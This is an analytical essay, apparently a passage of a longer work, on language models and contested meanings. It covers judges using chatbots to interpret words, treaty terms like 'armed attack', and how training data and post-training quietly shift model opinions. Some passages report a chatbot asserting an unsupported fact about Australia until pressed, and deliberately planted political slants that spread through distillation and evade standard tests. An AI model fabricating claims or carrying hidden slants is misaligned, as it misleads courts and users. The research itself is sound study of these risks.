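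Users can also choose the meaning themselves by supplying a definition, but small models don't always apply it well. *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions* found that giving Llama 3 8B a definition made its labels on HateCheck less consistent. This fits the drop in Llama's score that Melis and colleagues saw on the same test, though they suspect that HateCheck was in the model's training data, which would have inflated its score without a definition. More specific additions worked better. Telling Mistral that hate speech can be implicit, as in irony or coded language, reduced its errors on one class of difficult sentences from 18.75% to 15.71%. However, even a precise definition leaves vague cases undecided.

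For those, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method from Dave Willner, who has worked on content moderation. The model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and any case with inconsistent verdicts goes to the people who write the policy. If there are five paraphrases, and the model says "remove" with probability *q* each time, independently, then

chance of a flag = 1 − *q*⁵ − (1 − *q*)⁵.

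The method sends 94% of cases to a person when the model is evenly split (*q* = 0.5). It still sends 23% when the model is fairly sure (*q* = 0.95), which could mean a lot of review work for a large platform. In practice the verdicts wouldn't be fully independent, so both figures would be lower.

But if the model always applies the same contested meaning with full confidence, *q* is 1 and the method never flags anything. Paraphrases reveal where the model is uncertain, and it may not be uncertain about a word whose meaning people dispute. To catch those cases, the system would have to judge each one under rival definitions instead of different wordings. The market bombing would count as terrorism under both the Pakistan codebook and the Global Terrorism Database, so the system could accept that label. The checkpoint bombing would get different labels under the two, and the user could see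 that the answer depended on the definition.

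## Should courts ask a model what a legal word means?

Since 2024, a few American judges have asked chatbots about disputed words and facts. A judge can use a chatbot to find an overlooked reading, but its answers are weak evidence of how most people understand a word, and surveying people costs less than one might expect. Treaties raise a further problem, because the ordinary meaning of a term such as "armed attack" settles only the easiest cases.

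### Why courts look for ordinary meaning

American courts usually give the words of a law or contract their everyday sense, unless there is a clear sign that the drafters meant a technical one. The main justification is that most people who have to follow rules aren't specialists. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the Supreme Court considered whether a tariff on vegetables applied to imported tomatoes. Botanists class a tomato as a fruit, but the Court went by how people talk about food and held that the tariff applied.

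If a law defines a word, the definition replaces the everyday sense. But the definition may contain words that the law doesn't define. The Genocide Convention's definition of genocide, for example, uses "destroy" and "in part" without defining them. Ordinary meaning can therefore matter even for a term that has a legal definition.

### Three American cases

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an insurance policy that covered "landscaping". James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden border, and was later sued over a child's injury. The court ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. It relied on Snell's insurance application, which is part of the policy under Alabama law and in which he had stated that he did no work on playground equipment.

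Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about his struggle with the word. The dictionaries left it unclear whether landscaping has to involve plants or improve the look of a place. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt it wasn't landscaping, though he couldn't say why. ChatGPT then defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and answered that installing an in-ground trampoline could count. Google Bard's answer about the trampoline was more equivocal. Newsom's conclusion on whether models might help courts interpret texts was "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

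A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him, which would lengthen the robber's sentence. The court followed its precedents, held that he had, and upheld the longer sentence. Newsom and another judge, Robin Rosenbaum, thought the precedents were wrong because the robber never touched or confined the cashier. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its ordinary meaning ten times each. The wording varied, but the 30 answers shared the idea of bodily contact or some physical device or barrier.

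*Ross v. United States* (2025), a D.C. Court of Appeals case, concerned a question of fact rather than the meaning of a word. A trial judge convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car, with the windows slightly open, for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F day. The government argued that the danger was common knowledge. Two of the three appeal judges reversed the conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved how hot the car was or that the dog had shown signs of distress.

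Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in such conditions was harmful, and it answered with an unqualified yes. The majority responded by asking ChatGPT about a ten-year-old car from an earlier case, in which the same court had found too little evidence that the car was worth $1,000. ChatGPT estimated its value at $3,000 to $5,000. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and ChatGPT said it depended on factors such as mileage and condition.

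Each side got a favorable answer by choosing the question. Deahl also warned that ChatGPT is a bad measure of common knowledge, since it could identify element 41 as niobium. The same worry applies to words, because models are trained on a lot of legal writing and their answers may reflect senses of "restrained" that few ordinary speakers use.

### The case for asking

Newsom argues mainly that models learn from an enormous amount of everyday writing, from novels to comment threads, so they should be good at predicting how people use words. They can also explain phrases that dictionaries leave out. They cost little or nothing to use, and in his view they may make it harder for judges to cherry-pick. Judges who quote one dictionary rarely explain why they rejected the others, but Newsom published his question and all 30 answers in an appendix.

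Publishing the questions helps only if the judge publishes all of them. Otherwise, anyone could try twenty wordings and report only the one that gave the desired answer, which critics call "prompt shopping". Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen, who oppose "AI jurisprudence", are among those who have warned of it.

Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT-3.5 whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards are "vehicles", ran each prompt 100 times, and compared the answers with a survey of more than 2,800 people. They argued that a spread of answers is better evidence than a single best answer. Newsom similarly thinks the small differences among his 30 answers resemble those a pollster would hear from people on the street.

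That resemblance may be an accident. A model's answers vary partly because of a randomness setting called temperature, and turning it down makes them nearly identical without changing how people understand the phrase. The spread of answers isn't evidence of how much people disagree unless someone has checked it against a survey, as Engel and McAdams did for vehicles.

The most impressive results come from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term that the parties had negotiated, typically one about what happens if some event occurs, and asked lay readers, experienced lawyers and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. When the researchers changed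 other terms in a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction the changes implied.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of this success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual.

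James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein had argued that no experiment could show whether a model interprets correctly, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". The design answers this serious objection by hiding a real term, which creates a right answer to compare with. However, it tests whether a reader can work out what two parties agreed, while a court looking for ordinary meaning wants to know how typical readers would understand a word. If typical readers are right half the time and models 88% of the time, the models aren't reading the way typical readers do. That difference is an advantage in a dispute about what two companies intended, but a reason for caution in a dispute about ordinary meaning.

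### Comparing models with ordinary readers

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary meaning more directly, using 138 short insurance disputes. In one, Steve's policy covers "accessories" in his car, and an accident damages his satnav. About 30 people had judged each dispute in an earlier study. The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute, wording the question in nine ways that should all have led to the same verdict.

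The model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Some of this inconsistency might come from wordings that would also confuse people. The published counts show how often each wording produced a verdict that contradicted that model's most common verdict for the dispute.

| Question | Verdicts that contradicted the model's usual one |
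|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Much of the instability therefore comes from the models' trouble with negation, or a tendency to answer "yes", and has little to do with what "accessory" means. But even without the four worst wordings, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, with at least eight of its nine verdicts agreeing in 68 of the 138 disputes.

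The researchers also checked whether a model gave "covered" a higher probability when a larger share of people thought the person was covered. With the best wording for each model, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers, and those of one version of Llama 70B accounted for 52%. No other model got above 27%. After the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no, GPT-4 matched the majority's verdict in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

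Some of GPT-4's errors may not be about meaning. In one dispute, Belinda's insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracks. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her. The prompt was only about how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub in the house is surely one. Her claim looks weak because paint isn't water, so GPT-4 may have interpreted the disputed phrase exactly as people do.

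Most of the 15 models had little or no post-training. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test Newsom's main argument, that training on a vast amount of text is enough. The results count against that argument, but they don't show how a current chatbot would perform. In a 2026 follow-up, Dawson Petersen and two of the same researchers found that GPT-5 was fairly stable across wordings when allowed to reason, but its answers still didn't match people's well.

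Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. Choi then compared the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers. The results depended heavily on the phrasing, the model and the method of turning its output into an answer. Some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a different answer wasn't always a mistake.

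A model can change its answer when the question stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. Even with the temperature at zero, the models sometimes picked a different winner when asked the identical question again. Newsom's 30 definitions could vary harmlessly because they shared a core meaning, but a verdict picks one party or the other, so a small change can reverse it.

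For a judge, the important comparison is between a model and the alternatives. Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputed words from decided American cases and found that it agreed with most laypeople on 78% of them, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. He concluded that models can track what laypeople think at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. That is fair, but judges should be equally wary of their own intuition if it is wrong as often.

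Asking people is a better alternative to both. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful method would probably be a poll of 100 ordinary speakers. This can be cheap. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) paid 500 people an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took less than seven minutes, or about $700 in total. At that rate, paying the 100 people in Roberts's poll would cost about $140. Designing a survey takes more money and time, and the parties would fight over its wording, as they could over a prompt's.

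Patel and colleagues asked people and 26 models for 25 quantities that a court might have to judge reasonable, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should last. The models' answers were often within the human range, but they varied less than people's and tended to be more favourable to governments and companies. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people, though the researchers call these findings preliminary.

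Low variation in models' answers can hide a split among readers, which is a form of ambiguity collapse in a courtroom. If 55% of people would call the trampoline in *Snell* landscaping and 45% wouldn't, ten models might still all answer "yes".

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern when three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays. On a point the grading rules didn't cover, two examiners read the rules one way and the third read them differently. Of the models, 22 matched or came close to the reading shared by the two examiners. Three examiners are too few to show what most Thai lawyers think, but someone who consulted only the models could easily have missed that a trained examiner disagreed.

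### Would a reliable model be enough?

Grimmelmann and colleagues distinguish a reliability gap from an epistemic gap. The reliability gap is that models' answers aren't always consistent. The epistemic gap is that even a consistent answer may not reflect how people understand a word.

ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" is an example of the second gap. It began with "altering the visible features of an area of land". Snell's lawyers had already quoted Wikipedia's definition, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Newsom may therefore have received a paraphrase of a source he already had, rather than a summary of how millions of people use the word. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that this is common, because models are good at reproducing what people have written about a word's meaning, which can differ from how people use it.

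Even if a model could predict perfectly what share of people would apply a word to a given case, the court would still have to decide whether everyday usage is the right test, whether to follow speakers today or those alive when the law passed, and how large a majority is enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that asking for "the ordinary meaning" assumes there is one correct answer, and that most critics have attacked only the further assumption that a model can supply it.

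A perfect prediction would also lack legal authority. In *Deleon*, the models agreed with one another and with two of the judges about the ordinary meaning, but the defendant still lost because the precedents were binding. Judges can settle what a law means because a constitution or statute gives them that power. Accuracy wouldn't give that power to a model or a pollster.

In *Ross*, Judge John Howard wrote that his colleagues had used ChatGPT to think through the case but had not delegated the decision to it. Judges can more easily avoid delegating the decision if they ask a model about the word rather than the case. Newsom thought it might have been a mistake to ask whether the trampoline was landscaping. Asking about the outcome also allows factors unrelated to meaning to influence the answer. Posner and Saran, for example, found that newer models almost always upheld a conviction when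 precedent required it, but were less consistent when precedent required them to overturn it. They suggest that the models may have learned that most real appeals fail.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence, which the other side can challenge. This would improve on the three American cases, in which judges ran their own queries and the parties apparently had no chance to respond. They also suggest that companies could write a "choice of model" clause into a contract. Such a clause would give the model's answer some authority because both parties had agreed to it, but no similar agreement exists for a criminal statute or the UN Charter.

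### How treaties differ

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law. If the parties intended a special meaning, that meaning applies. Article 32 allows the use of drafting records, mainly to confirm a reading or to settle a meaning that remains unclear. The UN Charter is older than the Vienna Convention, but courts apply these rules to it as customary law.

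Ordinary meaning is therefore one part of a single exercise, and a court can't look it up first and then apply it. The relevant readers are also different, because states negotiated the Charter and apply it. Polling 100 English speakers would mean asking the wrong people.

### "Armed attack"

The ordinary meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the UN Charter rules out treating trade sanctions or hostile speeches as grounds for self-defence. The phrase "if an armed attack occurs" also fits an attack that has started better than one that might come in a few years, which somewhat weakens the legal case for preventive war.

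Even a model that predicts everyday usage perfectly can mislead a court when a word has a different legal meaning. Suppose border guards fire a few shots across a frontier and wound a soldier. Most English speakers would probably call that an armed attack. But in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an armed attack must be more serious in its scale and effects than a "mere frontier incident", so the shots might not qualify.

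The Charter's French text, which has equal authority, uses "agression armée" where the English has "armed attack". A judge who asked a model for the ordinary meaning of each phrase could get two different answers, and would then have to reconcile them in light of the Charter's purpose.

The disputed word in the Iran case, "imminent", comes from customary law, not Article 51, so the ordinary-meaning rule for treaties doesn't directly apply to it. Its meaning depends mainly on what states have done and accepted as law.

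A model may not report the everyday usage of "armed attack", because so much of the writing that contains the phrase is about international law. It is more likely to summarise what courts and scholars have written. That summary is useful for research but needs checking, because the leading models in HumRightsBench picked the right treaty article only about three times in four.

### Models and customary law

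The international lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis (2025) tested ChatGPT and Meta AI on customary law. They describe four roles a model could play: a collaborator that gathers material quickly, a confounder that leads lawyers into error, a creator that proposes new treaty language, or a corruptor that changes the content of the law.

Deeks and Hollis's tests were unscored conversations, but they give examples of the first two roles. ChatGPT correctly answered that customary law doesn't ban the death penalty, and explained why the states that still use it aren't just exceptions to a general ban. It also claimed that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. When asked for evidence, it offered sources about Australia's own 12-mile limit, and eventually acknowledged that it had no evidence of an objection. In another answer, it cited two Chinese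 cases as examples of courts enforcing the ban on torture, but the courts may have overturned those convictions mainly because somebody else had confessed.

Deeks and Hollis worry most about corruption. If lawyers came to treat a model's prediction as the law, governments would have a reason to fill the internet with their preferred readings. In *Snell*, Newsom saw little reason to fear that people would manipulate what they write online to skew a model's training data. That is plausible for "landscaping" but much less so for "armed attack", because governments already publish letters and legal memos to promote their readings of that phrase and would gain a good deal if models repeated them.

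What governments write about self-defence is also legitimate evidence of the law, so removing it from the training data would make a model worse. The difficulty is weighing it. In principle, customary law depends on how widely states accept a rule, not on how much each state publishes. But a model learns from text, and the United States and its scholars produce far more English text about self-defence than Sri Lanka does. If a model takes the most common reading in its training data as the general view, it could report a rule that a few prolific states support and many others have rejected or never discussed.

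A court could reduce this risk by asking the model for each state's position separately, with a source for every claim, and then checking the sources. The model would still do much of the searching, and a mistake like the one about Australia would be fairly easy to catch.

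## Does training shape a model's concepts without anyone noticing?

A government that publishes a lot about self-defence could influence what models write about it, even if no developer wants that. Experiments show that training can shift a model's political opinions by routes a developer might easily overlook. There is much less evidence that training changes how a model defines a word, and the best evidence comes from one question about China.

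"Unnoticed" can mean that the developer didn't intend the change, that users can't see it, or that standard tests don't detect it. A change can be unnoticed in one sense but not another. If a company deliberately trained a model to avoid the word "genocide", users might never find out. If training unintentionally led a model to call every protest a riot, users would soon spot it.

### What models read

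In pretraining, a model learns how often people use a word in each kind of context. Suppose 80 of every 100 reports about attacks on soldiers in some country call the attackers terrorists, and the other 20 call them insurgents. A model that predicts these reports well will give "terrorists" a probability of about 80% in a similar report. Nobody has chosen a definition of terrorism, and the proportions depend on who wrote the reports and which websites the developer could copy.

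State media are easy to copy because governments want people to read them and often don't charge. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. It also gives an example of sources applying different tests to the same question: in covering the war in Ukraine, Russian media emphasise who controls a territory, while Ukrainian media emphasise whose it is under international law.

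Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much Chinese state media appears in CulturaX, a public training dataset. They searched its Chinese portion for documents that shared long runs of words with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have kept most of the material.

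Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by further pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on news that the government had scripted, a second on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages with the matching state media removed. They then gave every copy the same ordinary post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

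The copies gave these answers, translated and shortened here, to the question "Is China an autocracy?"

| Extra pretraining | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, because the central government holds power |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, with the Communist Party leading the government |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democracy, because its socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

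This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of a contested concept. The last answer uses a rival conception of democracy, under which one party can rule on the people's behalf. But it is a single example, chosen to illustrate the results, and the model may have learned only that people describe China as democratic. Asking each copy about an invented one-party state with the same institutions would help show whether the concept itself changed. If the copy trained on scripted news called that state a democracy too, its concept would probably have changed, but if it called only China one, a change of stance would be likelier.

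Waight and colleagues believe that state media's influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. That is plausible, since the scripts were evidently meant for Chinese newspaper readers. Users can't see the influence, because a model's answer doesn't show which documents shaped it. The study provides less evidence on whether tests would catch it. A general ability test might not, but comparing the same model's answers in Chinese and English did reveal a difference.

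Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for extremist material in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, the pretraining corpus for the open OLMo family of models. They had several models search the sample using three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition concerns ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or replace liberal democracy. J.M. Berger's concerns groups that see hostile action against outsiders as necessary to their own success. Alex Schmid's lists traits such as fanaticism and a willingness to use any means.

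| Definition | Documents Gemma 4 selected | Still extremist after a check by GPT-4o mini | Extremist on expert reading, of ten sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | 195 | 150 | 5 |
| Schmid | 205 | 157 | 3 |
| Berger | 301 | 176 | 2 |

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the full corpus probably contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech, and they call their figures a lower bound. I am more cautious, because only ten of the 30 documents Mattheis read were extremist. Another six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, and four were news articles. The models must have missed some extremist documents, but they also selected many that don't belong, so the true number could be higher or lower.

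The study shows what is in the corpus, but not how the corpus affects a model. It does show one way a developer could shape a concept by accident. Anyone who filters out "extremist" documents before training has to use some definition of extremism, and Berger's would remove 301 documents while the British government's would remove 195. The developer might think of this as cleaning the data, but it would also change which uses of "extremism" the model is trained on.

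Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political content of training data with the opinions of the models that learned from it. They studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public. For each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, they scored the data as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing).

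They scored each model from its answers to 239 political statements. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already strong in most models before post-training.

That correlation doesn't show that each model got its opinions from its own data. The pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so they are nearly interchangeable for this purpose. If a model's opinions correlate at 0.88 with one dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's opinions must correlate at 0.71 or more with the second, even if the model was never trained on it. The comparison also covers only eight policies. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't establish cause.

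### What post-training rewards

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference optimisation often follows, using pairs of answers in which a person or another model has preferred one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β(*g*ₚ − *g*ᵣ)).

Here *g*ₚ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the preferred answer has become since this stage began, and *g*ᵣ measures the same for the rejected answer. β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more.

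Suppose raters consistently prefer "Many observers have called this genocide" to "This is genocide". Training will make the cautious wording more common, although no one has told the model anything about intent or protected groups. A user might think the model has a strict definition of genocide, when it has learned to attribute the word to others.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions expressed in models' answers through both stages of training. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during training and asked each copy 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, across 11 topics. They then used GPT-4o to label the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

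Fine-tuning quickly changed the opinions the model expressed, and the direction depended on the data. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. That share was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of general tasks and answers, barely increased its neutral answers but raised its supportive answers by 15 points. Alpaca was made to teach models to follow instructions, so the shift on immigration was presumably a side effect.

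Preference optimisation usually changed less, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the preferred and rejected answers expressing similar values. On the three topics they report, DPO moved no category by more than 13 points, but a related method, SimPO, raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

The models' scores on general ability tests didn't fall during fine-tuning, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the changes, though a short opinion survey would have caught them. The study measures only stance, and a model that becomes more supportive of immigration may still define "immigrant" the same way.

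Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, give the best evidence that political changes can escape both a developer's intentions and its tests. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then trained three models on sets in which one group supplied anything from 0% to 100% of the answers, and measured

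agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2).

If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. All five sequences of training methods amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities, so it wasn't just an effect of always picking the likelier answer, which can turn a modest majority into a large one. Having the models reason first reduced the amplification, but they still leaned towards whichever group had supplied more of the answers.

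Liu and colleagues then used some of these slanted models as teachers in distillation, the common practice of training a small model on a larger one's answers. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets of ordinary tasks, and small models from three different families were trained on the answers. For every combination of task set and model family, students whose teacher leaned towards one group agreed with that group more than students whose teacher leaned the other way. One set, MMLU, includes questions on law and ethics that might carry political views. Another, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, and a developer who distilled a model on it would have little reason to check for a political effect.

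The standard tests did little to reveal a political slant. Scores on eight tests of general ability didn't change systematically with the political mix, and scores on three tests of social bias didn't consistently follow it. A developer who found a slant might also struggle to remove it. Fine-tuning on balanced answers worked, but DPO with the same balance left the slant almost unchanged.

The researchers planted these slants deliberately, so the experiments show that hidden transfer is possible, but not how common it is in commercial models. They also measured which answers the models chose, but never asked the models what any political word meant.

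### Training models on party manifestos

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) ran the clearest causal test of political post-training in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and turned each into a question about whether the model agreed. They included each question with the answer options in both orders, which gave 20,000 training examples.

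The researchers used DPO to make a left-wing and a right-wing version of both Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained the left-wing versions to agree with the left-wing statements and disagree with the right-wing ones, and the right-wing versions to do the reverse. Each version had to agree with half of the statements and reject the other half, so it couldn't succeed just by learning to say "agree".

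Before and after training, the researchers asked Phi and Llama about 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Both models moved in the intended direction on most policies, and moved further to the right than to the left because they had started on the left. Although the training text was entirely in English, the opinions shifted in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages afterwards was in Llama's answers on the welfare state after right-wing training. When the models wrote short opinionated texts instead of choosing an answer, the left-trained versions were again further left than the right-trained ones.

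This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between data and opinions, because the models started out the same and only the rewarded answers differed. But it is evidence about opinions, not definitions. A model that learns to oppose a larger welfare state can keep the same idea of what a welfare state is. That idea probably has to stay similar, or the training wouldn't carry over so well to new statements on the subject.

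Weeber and colleagues intended to change the models' opinions, so their result doesn't show that developers change them by accident. But a developer could miss how far such a change spreads. A company that trained a model on English text and tested it only in English wouldn't see that the model's Italian answers had changed too. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and five widely used Western languages, so the effect might be weaker in Arabic or Chinese.

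### Why finished models can't show which step was responsible

Most people use language models only after training is over. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 finished models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Each model described 3,991 political figures in whichever of the UN's six official languages it supported, in response to prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable the writer of each description seemed, from very negative to very positive.

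The researchers tagged each figure with causes such as human rights or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag. Models from Western countries rated advocates of equality and minority groups relatively favourably. Models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the rest. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models did in Chinese. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders higher than the American models did.

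A weakness of the two-stage method is that each model rates its own writing, so a high score could mean either that the model writes warmly about someone or that it reads ordinary prose as warm. Having one model rate all the descriptions would separate these two explanations. The title also goes a little beyond the evidence, because nobody surveyed the creators. Their worldview is inferred from where each company is based.

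Even if the differences are exactly as reported, they can't show which part of training produced them. A Chinese model and an American one differ in at least six ways that could explain the result: pretraining data, data filtering, architecture, sample answers, raters and hidden instructions. Adding more models doesn't help much, because companies in the same country tend to share several of these features. The effect could come from Chinese websites, from post-training by Chinese staff or from deliberate compliance with state rules.

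A better comparison uses models that share a starting point. Silma, one of the models from the Middle East, is a version of Google's Gemma that a Saudi company trained further. If Silma and the Gemma model it was built from rated the same figures differently, the extra training would be the likely cause. Researchers would still need copies of the model from each stage of that training to tell which part caused the difference.

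Someone who asks a model who Snowden is hasn't asked for an opinion, and may not realise that another model would have described him more harshly. But the slant is visible in the text, and anyone can find it by asking two models the same question and comparing their answers.

### Looking for political ideas inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a separate network to break these lists into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular subject or behaviour. Their network analyses two models at once and reserves some features for patterns found in only one of them.

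A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B found some features in only one of the two models. Qwen's included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty and the status of Hong Kong. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism.

The researchers then turned the features up or down while the models wrote. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the Party feature up made it produce propaganda, and turning the feature down made it give a more truthful answer. This shows that the feature affects what Qwen writes and isn't only associated with the subject.

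Finding a feature only in the other model doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may represent it differently. They also make no claim about which part of training created the features. The results are somewhat unstable too. The Party feature appeared in all five of their training runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and some narrower features in only two or three.

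This method is meant to find differences between models that nobody has thought to test for. The political features are a poor example, because the researchers expected them from earlier research. A comparison of two other models produced a surprise, a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Most of the features that seemed to belong to only one model did not matter for its behaviour.

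For contested concepts, it would be most useful to compare the same model before and after post-training. A researcher could identify the features that activate when the model processes text about state violence, and check whether post-training had linked them more closely to the word "terrorism". Jiralerspong and Bricken's version of the method had trouble with this kind of comparison in early trials.

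### Can text convey what an institution does?

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) argue in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* that training on text leaves out part of what political words mean, no matter which texts a developer chooses.

Ceresa and Ceresa accept that institutions consist partly of language, since laws are texts and oaths are spoken. But the words "I sentence you to ten years" send someone to prison only if a judge says them with the authority to do so in court. The words get their force from the judge's role, the duties attached to it and the people who will carry out the sentence. A model learns to predict the words in a court ruling the same way it learns to predict those in a forum post about sentencing. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that it can imitate an institution's style without learning what makes the words binding. They borrow the distinction between the form of language and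 its meaning from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

GPT-4's explanations of American statutes give some support for this, because it used sentences from a dissent and an overturned case as if they were good law. However, it had received those sentences without the rest of the opinions, and a person could easily make the same mistake in that situation.

Texts record a great deal about who has authority. A judgment names the court and the parties, later judgments cite it, and newspapers report that the defendant went to prison. When an actor reads out the same judgment in a play, the text that follows is about the applause or the second act. A model has to use the difference between real and performed judgments to predict these texts well. People also learn much of what they know about institutions by reading. Most people have never seen the International Court of Justice at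 work, but they can understand that its judgments bind the states in a case and that its critics' blog posts don't.

This reply doesn't give a model the authority to impose a criminal sentence, even if the model understands what one does, but understanding an institution is different from having a role in it. The argument is strongest for practices that aren't written down, such as coders of political texts agreeing on a label by talking to each other, and weakest for law, which leaves an enormous written record.

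Ceresa and Ceresa also tested three open models. They told each model to pretend to be a "communal" person and then an "independent" one in 100 everyday situations, and used the differences in its internal numbers between the two roles to define a scale. They then placed the model's ordinary responses to 35 new situations on that scale, where 0 is the independent end and 1 the communal end. Llama 2 scored −0.047 on this scale and 0.707 on a similar one for honesty. Ceresa and Ceresa take the gap as evidence that developers have built honesty into models but neglected civic roles.

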